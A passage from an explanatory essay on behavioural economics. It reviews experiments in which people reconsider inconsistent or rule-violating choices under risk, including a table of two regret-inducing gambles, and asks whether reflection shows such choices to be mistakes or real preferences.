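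Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They then showed the students pairs of choices and asked whether it made sense for the two to be the same or different. Among the 237 who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent choices between different descriptions of the same decision fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%, and circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

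The researchers also asked about pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers just because someone had asked. Still, asking whether two choices should match may suggest that they should. Reconsidering had no clear effect on how much risk the students took on average, so it may mostly have removed random error. One kind of inconsistency, in which choices depended on what else could have happened, did not decline at all.

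Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, got very different results after changing Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the opposite rules, in case these had made the standard ones look better, and let people revise all their choices, whether or not they conflicted with a rule. They also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules, namely to avoid regret. In one of them, a number drawn at random determined what each gamble paid:

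| Probability | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles pay €30 20% of the time, but Gamble 1 pays €9 slightly more often (42% against 38%), so it is the better choice under the standard rule. But someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing when Gamble 2 would have paid €30.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and ended up rejecting it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Intentional violations were significantly more common than mistakes for three of the four rules they tested, including transitivity, but not for the rule that favours Gamble 1. They did not test the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so their results don't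 contradict the evidence that people regard decoy reversals as mistakes.

Someone who wants to avoid regret cares about the gamble they turned down, much as the steak refuser cares about the uneaten steak. If they still feel this way after seeing the rule and their own choices, an observer who trusts reflection should count the feeling as something they value. But reflection also depends on context. Sotala points out that settling one moral dilemma may weaken the feelings on the losing side, so the order in which people consider dilemmas can affect their conclusions. Nielsen and Rehbeck used different gambles and participants from Herweg and colleagues, so we don't know whether the same person would correct a choice in one experiment and defend it in the other.
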